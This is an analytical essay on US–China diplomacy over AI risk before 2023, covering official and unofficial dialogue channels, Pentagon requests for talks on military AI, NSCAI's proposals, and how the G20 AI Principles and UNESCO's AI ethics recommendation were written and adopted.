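# Whether US–China rivalry crowded out cooperative governance of AI risk before 2023

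## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 their governments have treated each other as rivals in trade, technology and military power. In June 2019 both endorsed the AI Principles of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, a short set of non-binding commitments with no inspections or penalties. At the end of 2022, the two governments still held no regular talks with each other about the risks of AI, although their delegates attended some of the same international meetings and American and Chinese experts met privately.

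A common claim is that US–China rivalry crowded out cooperation on AI risk before 2023, meaning that it prevented cooperation that would otherwise have happened. Scarce cooperation is not enough to show this, because two governments can also fail to discuss a subject when neither has given it much thought.

*Shaping AI's Future?*, an article on China's place in global AI governance, gives this explanation in nearly its pure form. Its latest references date from December 2021, when the gap was still open. It argues that competition between the two states "has often overridden the desire for transnational cooperation", and that both governments' habit of labelling AI a national security matter weakened the basis for working together. Most of its evidence concerns membership of international bodies. China does not belong to the G7, the Council of Europe or the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies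 whose AI recommendation the G20 used as its model. Two newer bodies, the Global Partnership on AI and the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense, brought democracies together partly to counter Chinese influence. This is good evidence that other states kept China out of much of the new AI governance. It is weaker evidence that the United States and China would have opened their own talks if relations had been better, which the crowding-out claim also requires.

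Other scholars share the suspicion. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", together with major policy documents. It finds that critics of the phrase repeatedly worry that such rhetoric damages joint research and the prospects for common rules. The review shows what scholars believe, but whether they are right about the years before 2023 depends on what the two governments did.

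### Securitization and the tracks of dialogue

Scholars who blame rivalry usually describe the mechanism as securitization, which means treating an issue as a threat to national security. This justifies exceptional measures and moves the issue out of ordinary policy. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain that the process begins when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, most often the nation. If the audience accepts this portrayal, the speaker gains licence to act urgently and set normal rules aside. The danger need not be real, because the process depends on persuading the audience.

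Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give reasons to doubt that cooperation must suffer once a government treats AI as a security issue. They coded the language of twenty-five American texts and found two quite different ways of talking about security. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, wrote about an adversary. Its report mentions China 696 times, and 10.67% of the passages coded in it are labeled "militarization", compared with 3.34% for "regulation". In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose drafters wrote about a hazard that government has to manage, "militarization" accounts for 1.60% and "regulation" for 20.32%.

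It matters for cooperation whether two states fear the same hazard or each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to biological weapons, where states first gave up their own programmes out of national self-interest and only later negotiated the treaty that bans them. Where each state mainly fears the other, they expect heavier military investment, less caution and harder negotiations. Official documents that call AI a security issue therefore can't settle the claim unless we know what the officials feared. The collection of documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use is also small and entirely American.

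Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government used security language to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Tension with other great powers contributed to this, but so did old anxieties about technological backwardness and the regime's security. Some of the language that sounded like a challenge in Washington was meant for provincial officials in China.

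"Dialogue" also needs defining, because diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. In an official channel, or Track I, serving officials speak for their governments. A Track II dialogue brings together experts and former officials, whose conclusions do not bind anyone. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials join outside experts but take part in a private capacity. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that the unofficial tracks lack the weight of traditional diplomacy but can keep communication going when officials are not speaking to each other. They can also lead to formal agreements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of Track II talks. NTI also describes a dialogue on nuclear issues in which serving and retired officials met Chinese counterparts despite wider tensions.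 An unofficial AI dialogue, such as the one between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, therefore does not fill the gap in official talks, but it is evidence that some contact continued.

### The rivalry from 2017 to 2022

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition", asks for close links between civilian and military research, and wants AI to strengthen national defence. It also promises to take part in the global governance of AI and to "deepen international cooperation on AI laws and regulations".

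The Trump administration set out its own view that December in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017). It wrote that China and Russia "challenge American power, influence, and interests", and that the earlier policy of turning rivals into partners through engagement had rested on a mostly false premise. It named AI among the technologies in which the country had to keep its advantage, and proposed stricter visa procedures to stop the theft of research. But it also wrote that the intentions of both countries were "not necessarily fixed" and that the United States "stands ready to cooperate across areas of mutual interest". Some later writers have described the document as harsher than it was. For instance, He and Heeks say it named China a "strategic competitor", the phrase that became standard in Washington. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump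 ‘America First’ national security strategy sees China, Russia as US rivals*, the plural "strategic competitors" occurs once in the text, without specific reference to China.

Neither government had ruled out talks about AI when the rivalry took shape. Such assurances are easy to give, so what happened afterwards matters more.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put several of China's best-known AI companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send American goods and technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added twenty Chinese government bodies and eight companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu. The department cited their alleged role in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the western region where the Chinese authorities have kept the Uyghur population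 under mass surveillance. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was apparently the first time the department had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under its export rules.

Accounts of the technology rivalry usually include the blacklisting, and fairly so, but its stated reason and its timing fit the crowding-out story imperfectly. The department cited repression and did not mention a race for AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019), it acted on the eve of a new round of trade talks in Washington. Those talks went ahead, and the two governments signed a trade agreement in January 2020. Hostility over technology did not stop them from negotiating on a subject where both wanted a result.

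The last and largest event came on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department, by then under the Biden administration, restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier measures had mostly targeted named companies, but these applied to the whole country. He and Heeks describe chip controls of this kind as a response to perceived threats from Chinese cyber operations and military capabilities, and record Beijing's complaint of a "cold war mentality". The controls are among the clearest cases of a government treating AI capability itself as a security matter. But they came twelve weeks before the end of 2022, so while they may explain why talks did not begin that winter, they cannot explain why none had begun in the previous five years.

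### What governments meant by AI risk

Officials in those years also had different dangers in mind from those that dominate discussion now. In its 2017 plan, the State Council listed changes to employment, violations of privacy, disruption of law and social norms, and challenges in international relations. It gave priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. One phrase, "robot alienation", refers to a more distant danger and appears in a list of problems for countries to study together.

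Some four years later, *Shaping AI's Future?* gives much the same list. The article cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that up to 100 million people in China might have to change jobs by 2030, and a data leak at the Chinese company SenseNets that exposed up to 2.56 million users. It adds the widening gap between rich and poor countries, and the question of who is responsible when a weapon that chooses its own target kills someone. Biased algorithms, above all in face recognition, were prominent in the debate in the United States and Europe. The main military subject was lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, although states disagree on the exact definition.

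Frontier AI risk means severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Researchers had written about loss of control for years, but governments had barely taken it up, partly because most officials had never encountered a general-purpose system that seemed capable enough to worry about. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the period ends. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) reports that the chatbot's success raised fears in China for the country's strategic position and the regime's ideological security, and that the government responded with rules on generative AI. The American documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite as presenting humanity as a whole as in danger all date from 2023 or later. This suggests similar timing in the United States, though only tentatively, because they chose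 their texts by hand.

Rivalry can crowd out cooperative governance only if someone wanted it. Autonomous weapons were a recognized problem, and there was at least some interest in rules for them. *Shaping AI's Future?* reports the view of Fu Ying, a veteran Chinese diplomat, that Beijing was highly interested in norms to limit the danger. But before late 2022 there were hardly any proposals on frontier AI risk that rivalry could have displaced. Conflating the two subjects makes the lost opportunity look larger than it was.

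### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim is true only if the two governments had no shared official channel on AI risk, rivalry was the reason, and something of value was lost as a result. The channel may have been missing for reasons that had little to do with rivalry. Even if rivalry was the reason, the talks it blocked might have achieved little.

The evidence for whether a channel existed would be joint statements, the names and agendas of working groups, and readouts, which are each government's published summaries of its meetings. A single series of meetings between serving American and Chinese officials, with AI risk as a regular item, would refute the claim. A passing remark at a summit would not, and neither would both countries taking part in a UN meeting with dozens of other delegations. Governments do not publish every conversation, so the most the record can support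 is that no such channel was documented. *Shaping AI's Future?* stresses how thoroughly Western-led bodies shut China out, but it also counts the G20 and the UN group on autonomous weapons as places where Beijing did have a say, which is evidence against any stronger claim of total silence.

Causation is the difficult part to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the rivalry had been milder. The strongest evidence would be an offer of talks that one side refused, or a dialogue that one side broke off, citing the rivalry. If Washington and Beijing kept up official talks on other sensitive subjects through the same years, hostility alone does not explain the lack of talks on AI. And if the United States had no standing talks on frontier AI risk with Britain or Japan either, the lack of talks with China needs no special explanation. *Shaping AI’s Future?* and many of the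 critics whom He and Heeks surveyed emphasize rivalry. Zeng's 2021 article gives grounds for doubt, since it finds domestic motives behind much of China's security language. So do Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who think that fear of a common danger can lead rivals to negotiate.

To show that rivalry caused a loss, one has to say what earlier talks would have produced. The most likely candidates are confidence-building measures, modest steps such as a hotline or a notification that lower the chance of misreading a rival. The best available test is to look at what the two governments agreed once they started talking, in 2023 and after, and ask whether they could have agreed to the same text sooner and whether anyone was harmed by the delay. *Shaping AI's Future?* argues that competition caused a real loss, because it drew attention away from ethical problems that every country shares. A sceptic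 can cite the same paper, which describes the G20 as a "talk shop" with no secretariat to turn its ideas into practice. A US–China working group on AI in 2019 might have been no better equipped to act on its ideas.

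## Did the two governments have any bilateral channel on AI risk before 2023?

The United States and China had no working group on AI before 2023. They had official channels on hacking, trade, science and military safety, and several of these could have taken up AI. Fu and Allen (2020) described this gap in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, after leading unofficial talks on military AI. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, saw "a marked absence of any sustained government-to-government dialogue" on what AI meant for national security. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that the two countries should "start official discussions". Allen's wording does not rule out a brief exchange, and at least one took place nine months later.

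### Channels built for other subjects

In 2015 the two governments quickly set up a channel during a dispute. On 16 September President Obama called alleged Chinese hacking of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later, as Xi Jinping's visit ended, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) announced that the two presidents would expand cooperation on a range of subjects.

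On hacking, the two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, and to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side responded. According to the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement*, the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead for the United States, joined by the FBI and the intelligence agencies. A Chinese minister would bring officials from public security, state security, justice and the internet regulator. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* adds that a hotline for cyber incidents would connect to one of the two American departments.

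The dialogue covered crime and theft but not AI, and neither government had yet published a national AI strategy. The most likely place to raise AI was a smaller group of senior experts on norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces the text that mentions this group. If the group had lasted, it could have gone on to discuss attacks that use AI.

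Channels like this were easy to close. The 2015 dialogue replaced a cyber working group that China had suspended, according to the EastWest Institute, after American prosecutors indicted five serving Chinese army officers for hacking. In 2022, Beijing again suspended talks in protest, on a larger scale.

The Trump administration reorganized the talks in April 2017, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Florida and set up four dialogues covering diplomacy and security, the economy, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural matters. The first was the natural place to discuss military AI because the American secretaries of state and defence led it together. It met in June 2017, a month before China published its AI plan, and again in November 2018, when both governments were treating AI as a strategic technology. The subjects that officials publicized were older disputes such as North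 Korea and the South China Sea. The dialogue did not meet again, and the other three also lapsed.

Ryan Hass, who had handled China policy in the Obama White House, wrote in Brookings' *Readout from the Biden-Xi Virtual Meeting* (2021) that there were "no real functioning channels of communication" between the capitals when Joe Biden took office in January 2021. This is a little too sweeping, since defence officials had met in January 2020, the same month the two governments signed their trade agreement. But it fits John Allen's account from a month earlier, which mentions a breakdown in direct communication "across a range of issues". AI was one of many subjects without a forum by then, which makes it harder to argue that officials had singled it out.

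The two countries also had an agreement on science and technology, signed in 1979, which stayed in force through all this and was renewed at intervals, including in 2018. It gave government agencies a legal framework for joint research in fields such as public health and the environment. In principle it could have covered research on making AI systems safe, but it was not designed for discussing what either state might do with them. When the governments renewed it in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

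Researchers could work together without the agreement. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose scientists most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and has kept that position. They find cooperation between the two governments much more limited.

### The Pentagon's requests to discuss military AI

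The best evidence that someone tried to open official talks comes from Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

He wrote about this in 2022, after leaving government, in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. He says that during his time in the job, the Defense Department twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing AI risk, and both times the Chinese side refused to allow the topic on the agenda. The American government had not acknowledged this publicly, though he says the facts were unclassified.

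He was worried about an accident. Machine-learning systems can fail in ways that older software does not, and an American programme to make its own systems reliable does not make Chinese ones reliable. If a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reported an American surprise attack, Chinese commanders might start a war by launching what they believed was a counterattack.

Chinese public statements in the same period were much more favourable to dialogue. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the two militaries would need more rules on AI, and Fu Ying called for official talks. At the G20 in November 2020, Xi proposed a meeting on AI. Gregory Allen gives such appeals little weight. He argues that China had little to gain from a real exchange because it was already winning praise for favouring dialogue and learning about American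 safety practice from what the Pentagon published. He also thinks that Chinese diplomats at the United Nations could not make up for the lack of such an exchange, because the army belongs to the Communist Party and the foreign ministry cannot speak for it with authority.

In his later testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen (2023) says that the Pentagon "has repeatedly been refused" talks on military AI risk. But he also says that at the 2021 Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the regular meeting between the two defence establishments, he gave the American presentation on how to keep military AI from causing unintended clashes and escalation. This is hard to reconcile with the Chinese side having twice kept the topic off the agenda. The Americans may have raised it in their own speaking time, or the refusals may have concerned a separate dialogue.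 Either way, serving American officials spoke to their Chinese counterparts about AI risk at an official bilateral meeting in September 2021.

A presentation by one side does not amount to a channel, and nobody has documented a Chinese reply or a second session. The presentation does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the two governments never discussed the subject.

The account of the refusals relies on one American witness, whose stated aim was to show that China was "the one refusing to talk". He was in a position to know, however, and what he describes fits Beijing's conduct on nuclear weapons. According to Pacific Forum (2022), China was still rejecting a strategic nuclear dialogue by late 2019 despite repeated American invitations. McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that several administrations had tried to engage China on strategic security,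 mostly without success.

Over 15 years, a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on unofficial "Track 1.5" meetings with China on nuclear issues, which served as a substitute for official talks. According to CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the agency ended its support in 2019 because Chinese participation was falling and American officials were frustrated that Beijing would not agree to official talks.

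There is no known case of Washington turning down a Chinese request for bilateral AI talks. Fu made her appeal publicly, after she had left the foreign ministry, and Xi addressed his proposal to the whole G20.

### What the American AI commission proposed in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) treated China mostly as an adversary in its March 2021 final report, but it also wanted the United States to talk to China. According to the summary of the report's *Chapter 9*, winning the AI competition requires the White House to organize for it and the country to settle the principles on which it will continue cooperating with competitors. Even the officials and executives who had done most to present AI as a contest did not think this ruled out diplomacy.

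NSCAI proposed two separate channels. The first was a Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue, which the State Department would lead with the White House science office. Under the detailed plan in NSCAI's *Chapter 9* (2021), the two governments would use it to find joint projects on problems such as climate change, public health and natural disasters, and to air complaints about particular uses of AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Officials would list disputes, for example on privacy, technical standards and intellectual property, and set milestones for resolving them. The plan also included staff exchanges and data sharing, provided that access was reciprocal.

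The other was a Strategic Security Dialogue, which would cover weapons. Military, diplomatic and security officials would discuss how each side tested AI-enabled weapons, what its doctrine was, and how a conventional conflict might escalate faster than anyone intended. In time they might agree on confidence-building measures. The United States already had such a dialogue with Russia and had begun to use it to discuss new technologies. The commissioners wanted to keep this channel separate from the science dialogue so that political quarrels would be less likely to interrupt it.

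The commissioners knew that the second proposal would be difficult, since China had resisted a dialogue of this kind "for nearly a decade". So the resistance began around 2011 or 2012, well before the AI rivalry took shape. But NSCAI's *Chapter 4* also reports growing evidence that China wanted formal talks about military AI. The evidence, given in a footnote, was that Chinese experts had taken an active part in several Track II dialogues. If Gregory Allen's account is right, the commissioners read too much into this. The scholars and retired officials who attended such meetings may well have wanted official talks, but they did not decide what the army would discuss.

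The same chapter recommended that the United States state publicly that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, repeat this in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China to say the same. The commissioners thought such promises useful even though no one could verify them, because a state that believes its rivals are keeping humans in control has less reason to automate its own forces.

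By the end of 2022, the United States had carried out its half of this recommendation. Its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed it to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had joined it in a similar statement that summer. China had made no matching commitment. It is unclear whether American officials asked Beijing for one before 2023, but Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control its Nuclear Arms* reports that they were asking by May 2024. Xi and Biden agreed on the principle in November 2024, after what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy".

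The science and technology dialogue never began. It was the only proposal that would have given civilian AI a regular place in relations between the two governments, but it came from an advisory body whose recommendations did not bind the administration. There is no sign that the Biden administration put it to Beijing. At the Brookings event in November 2021, Jessica Brandt, who directed policy for the institution's AI initiative, said the important work on technology and values was happening elsewhere, citing the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and a new technology council with the European Union.

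### From the 2021 summit to the break of August 2022

The closest thing to the commission's security dialogue came out of the first video summit between Biden and Xi, on 15 November 2021. At Brookings the next morning, John Allen asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether the leaders had discussed China's growing nuclear arsenal, its recent test of an orbital weapon, and new technologies, particularly in cyber operations and hypersonic missiles. Sullivan answered that Biden had raised the need for talks on strategic stability "around the sorts of issues you just described". Senior teams covering security, technology and diplomacy would lead the talks. Sullivan said the two presidents had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussions".

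Neither man mentioned AI, although one of them had spent more than a year in private talks about it. Sullivan's long list of subjects for coordination included climate change, the pandemic, Iran, North Korea, energy supplies and trade, but not AI. A broad conversation about strategic stability could have led to AI, but Sullivan said the two countries had nothing as mature as the American dialogue with Russia.

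Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, finds that the official dialogues had made little progress nearly three years after the agreement because the two sides meant different things by "strategic stability". American officials use the phrase for a situation in which neither side is tempted to strike first or to race for more weapons. Chinese leaders use it for the health of the whole relationship, which to them requires the United States to accept China's political system and respect what Beijing calls its core interests. They wanted to stabilize political relations before taking up nuclear issues. On that view, talks about AI in weapons would also have had to wait.

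After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China broke off several talks with the United States. The Washington Times (2023) lists talks between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, as well as civilian talks on crime, drugs, climate change and the return of illegal immigrants.

AI does not appear on the list. Beijing was choosing contacts whose loss Washington would notice, and official AI talks would have been an obvious candidate if there had been any, so the omission is modest evidence that none existed. But the suspension closed the defence policy talks, the only bilateral forum in which American officials are known to have raised AI risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High Level Talks* dates the last round before the suspension to September 2021,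 when Gregory Allen gave his presentation. China cancelled the 2022 round, and the series resumed only in January 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *'Important step': US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024).

Climate talks recovered much sooner. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Bali in November 2022, about three months after the break and five weeks after the American chip controls. As with trade in 2020, the rivalry did not stop the two governments from talking about a subject both wanted to discuss.

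### How far the claim holds

Later accounts from both countries agree that official AI talks began after 2022. Bucknall and colleagues find that AI first became a summit-level topic for Biden and Xi in 2023. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* both call the Geneva meeting of May 2024 the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. On the Chinese side, Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024) lists the contacts that prepared the ground for Geneva, all of them multilateral meetings or Track II dialogues. Sun and Liu work at the Tsinghua University centre that Fu chaired, and a Chinese institution that wanted to show Beijing had long favoured cooperation would have had good reason to mention any earlier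 official channel.

The claim is therefore correct that the United States and China had no official channel before 2023 in which AI risk was a regular item. The only known exception is a single American presentation to Chinese defence officials. The Pentagon asked for talks on military AI and, by Gregory Allen's account, the Chinese army declined, so there was an offer that rivalry could have blocked. Neither government is known to have asked for talks on frontier AI risk.

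## What did the two countries agree to through the G20 and UNESCO?

The United States and China had no forum of their own for AI, but they could still endorse the same text when a larger group proposed one, as they did at the G20 in June 2019. In November 2021, China joined in adopting a recommendation on the ethics of AI at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization. The United States did not take part because it had left UNESCO almost three years earlier.

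### From the OECD to the G20

The G20 principles began at the OECD, which China does not belong to. According to the OECD, its digital economy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to identify principles that might foster trust in AI. Ministers adopted the resulting principles on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) notes that they included the United States but not China.

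The Trump administration liked the OECD principles. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, called them "a historic step", according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. On the day of adoption, *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019) presented them as a new international agreement for building trustworthy AI. Alexander worked for an agency of the Commerce Department, and less than five months later the department blacklisted several Chinese AI companies.

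Japan chaired the G20 that year and brought the text to a wider group. On 9 June, eighteen days after the OECD adopted it, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers attached a version of it to their joint statement at a meeting in Tsukuba. The G20 (2019) committed its members to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles that "are attached in Annex and are non-binding". According to the OECD, the G20's leaders endorsed the principles in Osaka later that month.

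The annex has two halves, and the G20 did not treat them alike.

| Status | Heading | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The G20 "supports" | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality |
| The G20 "supports" | Human-centered values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as a capacity for human decision |
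| The G20 "supports" | Transparency and explainability | Make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the outcome |
| The G20 "supports" | Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe throughout their life, keep them traceable and manage their risks |
| The G20 "supports" | Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of AI systems |
| The G20 "takes note of" | Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public funding and open datasets |
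| The G20 "takes note of" | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Develop infrastructure and ways to share data and knowledge |
| The G20 "takes note of" | Shaping an enabling policy environment | Help systems move from research into use, and review existing rules |
| The G20 "takes note of" | Building human capacity and preparing for labor market transformation | Train workers and help those who lose their jobs |
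| The G20 "takes note of" | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Work together in the OECD and elsewhere, and promote global technical standards |

In diplomatic usage, governments that take note of a text acknowledge it without agreeing to it. The G20 ministers supported the five principles, which apply mainly to "AI actors", the organizations and people who build or run AI systems. They only took note of the five recommendations, which are addressed to governments. The ministers gave no reason for treating the two lists differently. One likely reason is that the last recommendation is for governments to work together "in the OECD", and China, India and Russia are not members.

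A police force that runs a face-recognition system is presumably an AI actor too. But the annex doesn't define the term, and references to "the context" qualify four of the five principles.

The principle on safety deals most directly with AI risk. It calls for AI systems to function properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, and not to pose "unreasonable safety risk". Developers and operators should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can analyse why it produced a given result. They should also manage risks continuously at each phase of the system's life, including bias and risks to privacy, digital security and safety.

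Read generously, this covers much of what people now call frontier AI risk. For example, a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon is a case of foreseeable misuse. But the ministers set no threshold for an "unreasonable" risk and no test that a system had to pass. The challenges they listed were labour markets, privacy, security, ethical issues, the digital divide and the need for training, but not weapons or loss of human control.

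### Why a trade war did not prevent agreement

In the two weeks before the OECD adopted its text, Washington had raised tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese goods and put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. Trade was on the same agenda as AI when the G20 ministers met in Tsukuba. In their joint statement, they affirmed only "the need to handle trade tensions". The chairs used stronger language in a separate statement under their own names (reprinted in Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合*, 2020), which recorded that many ministers had expressed serious concerns about the tensions. Hosts often issue such statements when they can't get every delegation to sign a common text, but the Japanese hosts did get a common text on AI.

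Agreement on AI was easier for several reasons, most obviously because neither government had to change a law, disclose anything or give up a technology. The principles also matched what nearly everyone was already saying. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence* cites a review of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which accountability, privacy or fairness appeared in about 80 percent and safety in over 70 percent.

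Both countries also had something to gain. The United States had already approved the text at the OECD, and the G20 extended it to countries that had not. According to Brookings, such principles reflect "shared democratic liberal values", and the attention to ethical AI came partly from worry about how China was using the technology. The G20 text keeps the reference to democratic values, so China supported a sentence that some Americans saw as directed against it.

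The G20 was a good place for China to have a say in new rules. *Shaping AI's Future?* traces this interest to the 2008 financial crisis, after which Chinese scholars debated whether to drop Deng Xiaoping's maxim that the country should keep a low profile and never claim leadership. Under Xi Jinping, the government chose a more active role. AI looked promising because its rules were still unwritten, whereas those of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had been in place for decades. China was also a founding member of the G20, and the Tsukuba statement credits its 2016 presidency with starting the group's discussion of the digital economy.

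The G20 setting probably also helped. Japan held the chair and the OECD text was the starting point, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to ask the other for anything or appear to concede. Rivalry clearly did not prevent this form of cooperation, even in one of the worst months of the trade war, which counts against any claim that the two governments could not agree on anything about AI. But this was an easy test because the text placed no burden on either government, and talks about military systems would have been far more demanding.

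### Xi's proposal for a meeting

Seventeen months later, on 21 November 2020, Xi told the other G20 leaders by video that China supported more dialogue on AI. He proposed "a meeting on this in due course" to advance the G20 AI Principles (Xi 2020, *Together, Let Us Fight COVID-19 and Create a Better Future*). The Chinese version is slightly more definite, referring to a meeting devoted to the subject.

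Xi proposed the AI meeting in a single sentence of a speech about vaccines, debt relief and supply chains, and gave no date, host or agenda. Just before that, he had promoted China's Global Initiative on Data Security as a basis for rules on digital governance, so the AI meeting was part of a larger effort to get Chinese proposals onto the international agenda. But he chose to build on principles the OECD had written rather than offer a Chinese alternative.

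The G20 had already held a dialogue on 1 June that year about trustworthy AI in the pandemic response (G20, 2020). It included participants from outside government and used background papers by the OECD. Members also filled in short questionnaires on AI in health and education. Xi presumably wanted something more senior and more political.

No meeting is known to have resulted from the proposal, and it is unclear why. Xi made it less than three weeks after the American presidential election, when the Trump administration had two months left in office. The proposal may have lapsed, and nobody has documented an American refusal.

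China kept raising the subject at the G20. At the November 2024 summit, Xi called for more international governance of AI so that AI would not be a game of rich countries, according to Global Times' *Xi says AI should not be a game of the rich countries* (2024). A year later in Johannesburg, Premier Li Qiang urged the group to promote "effective governance" of AI, according to RTHK's *Premier makes AI appeal at G20 summit* (2025). By then the G20 had a task force on AI and data governance, an initiative of South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence* covers the task force.

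### How UNESCO wrote its recommendation

UNESCO's process was longer and much more open than the G20's. Its member states commissioned a text in November 2019, and in March 2020 the director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all regions to draft it. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), they produced a first version in six weeks of work, revised it after a public consultation, and sent it to governments in September 2020. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments.

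Delegates from 102 states then negotiated online in April and June 2021. They got through so little of the draft in April that the Kuwaiti chair added three weeks of consultations before the June session. Delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments.

The rapporteur named the countries that asked for their objections to be recorded. Russia and Iran objected repeatedly. For instance, they opposed a reference to the "precedence of human rights" and wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation. Britain, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco each raised narrower points. The rapporteur never named China as an objector, but Chinese delegates may still have objected, because several failed proposals were attributed only to "a few Member States". One of those proposals would have added language against "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions.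 This could have brought the US–China dispute over technology into the text. Most delegates rejected it as outside UNESCO's mandate.

Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought them unnecessary, since everyone knew that a recommendation is not binding, but they accepted the addition and then used it as a reason not to weaken the text further. This helps to explain how governments with such different practices could approve some very firm sentences.

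UNESCO's General Conference adopted its recommendation on AI ethics on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states, including China, backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021).

### Surveillance, safety and Chinese practice

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." No state, not even Russia or Iran, asked the rapporteur to record a reservation about this sentence, which has no counterpart in the G20 principles.

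UNESCO also went further than the G20 on safety. It called on states and international organizations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that people could assess systems objectively. It said developers who find that a system may threaten human rights should test it broadly before putting it on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. As a rule, life and death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems". That provision could apply to weapons, although the recommendation covers only matters within UNESCO's mandate, and most delegates had declined to add more references to peace and security.

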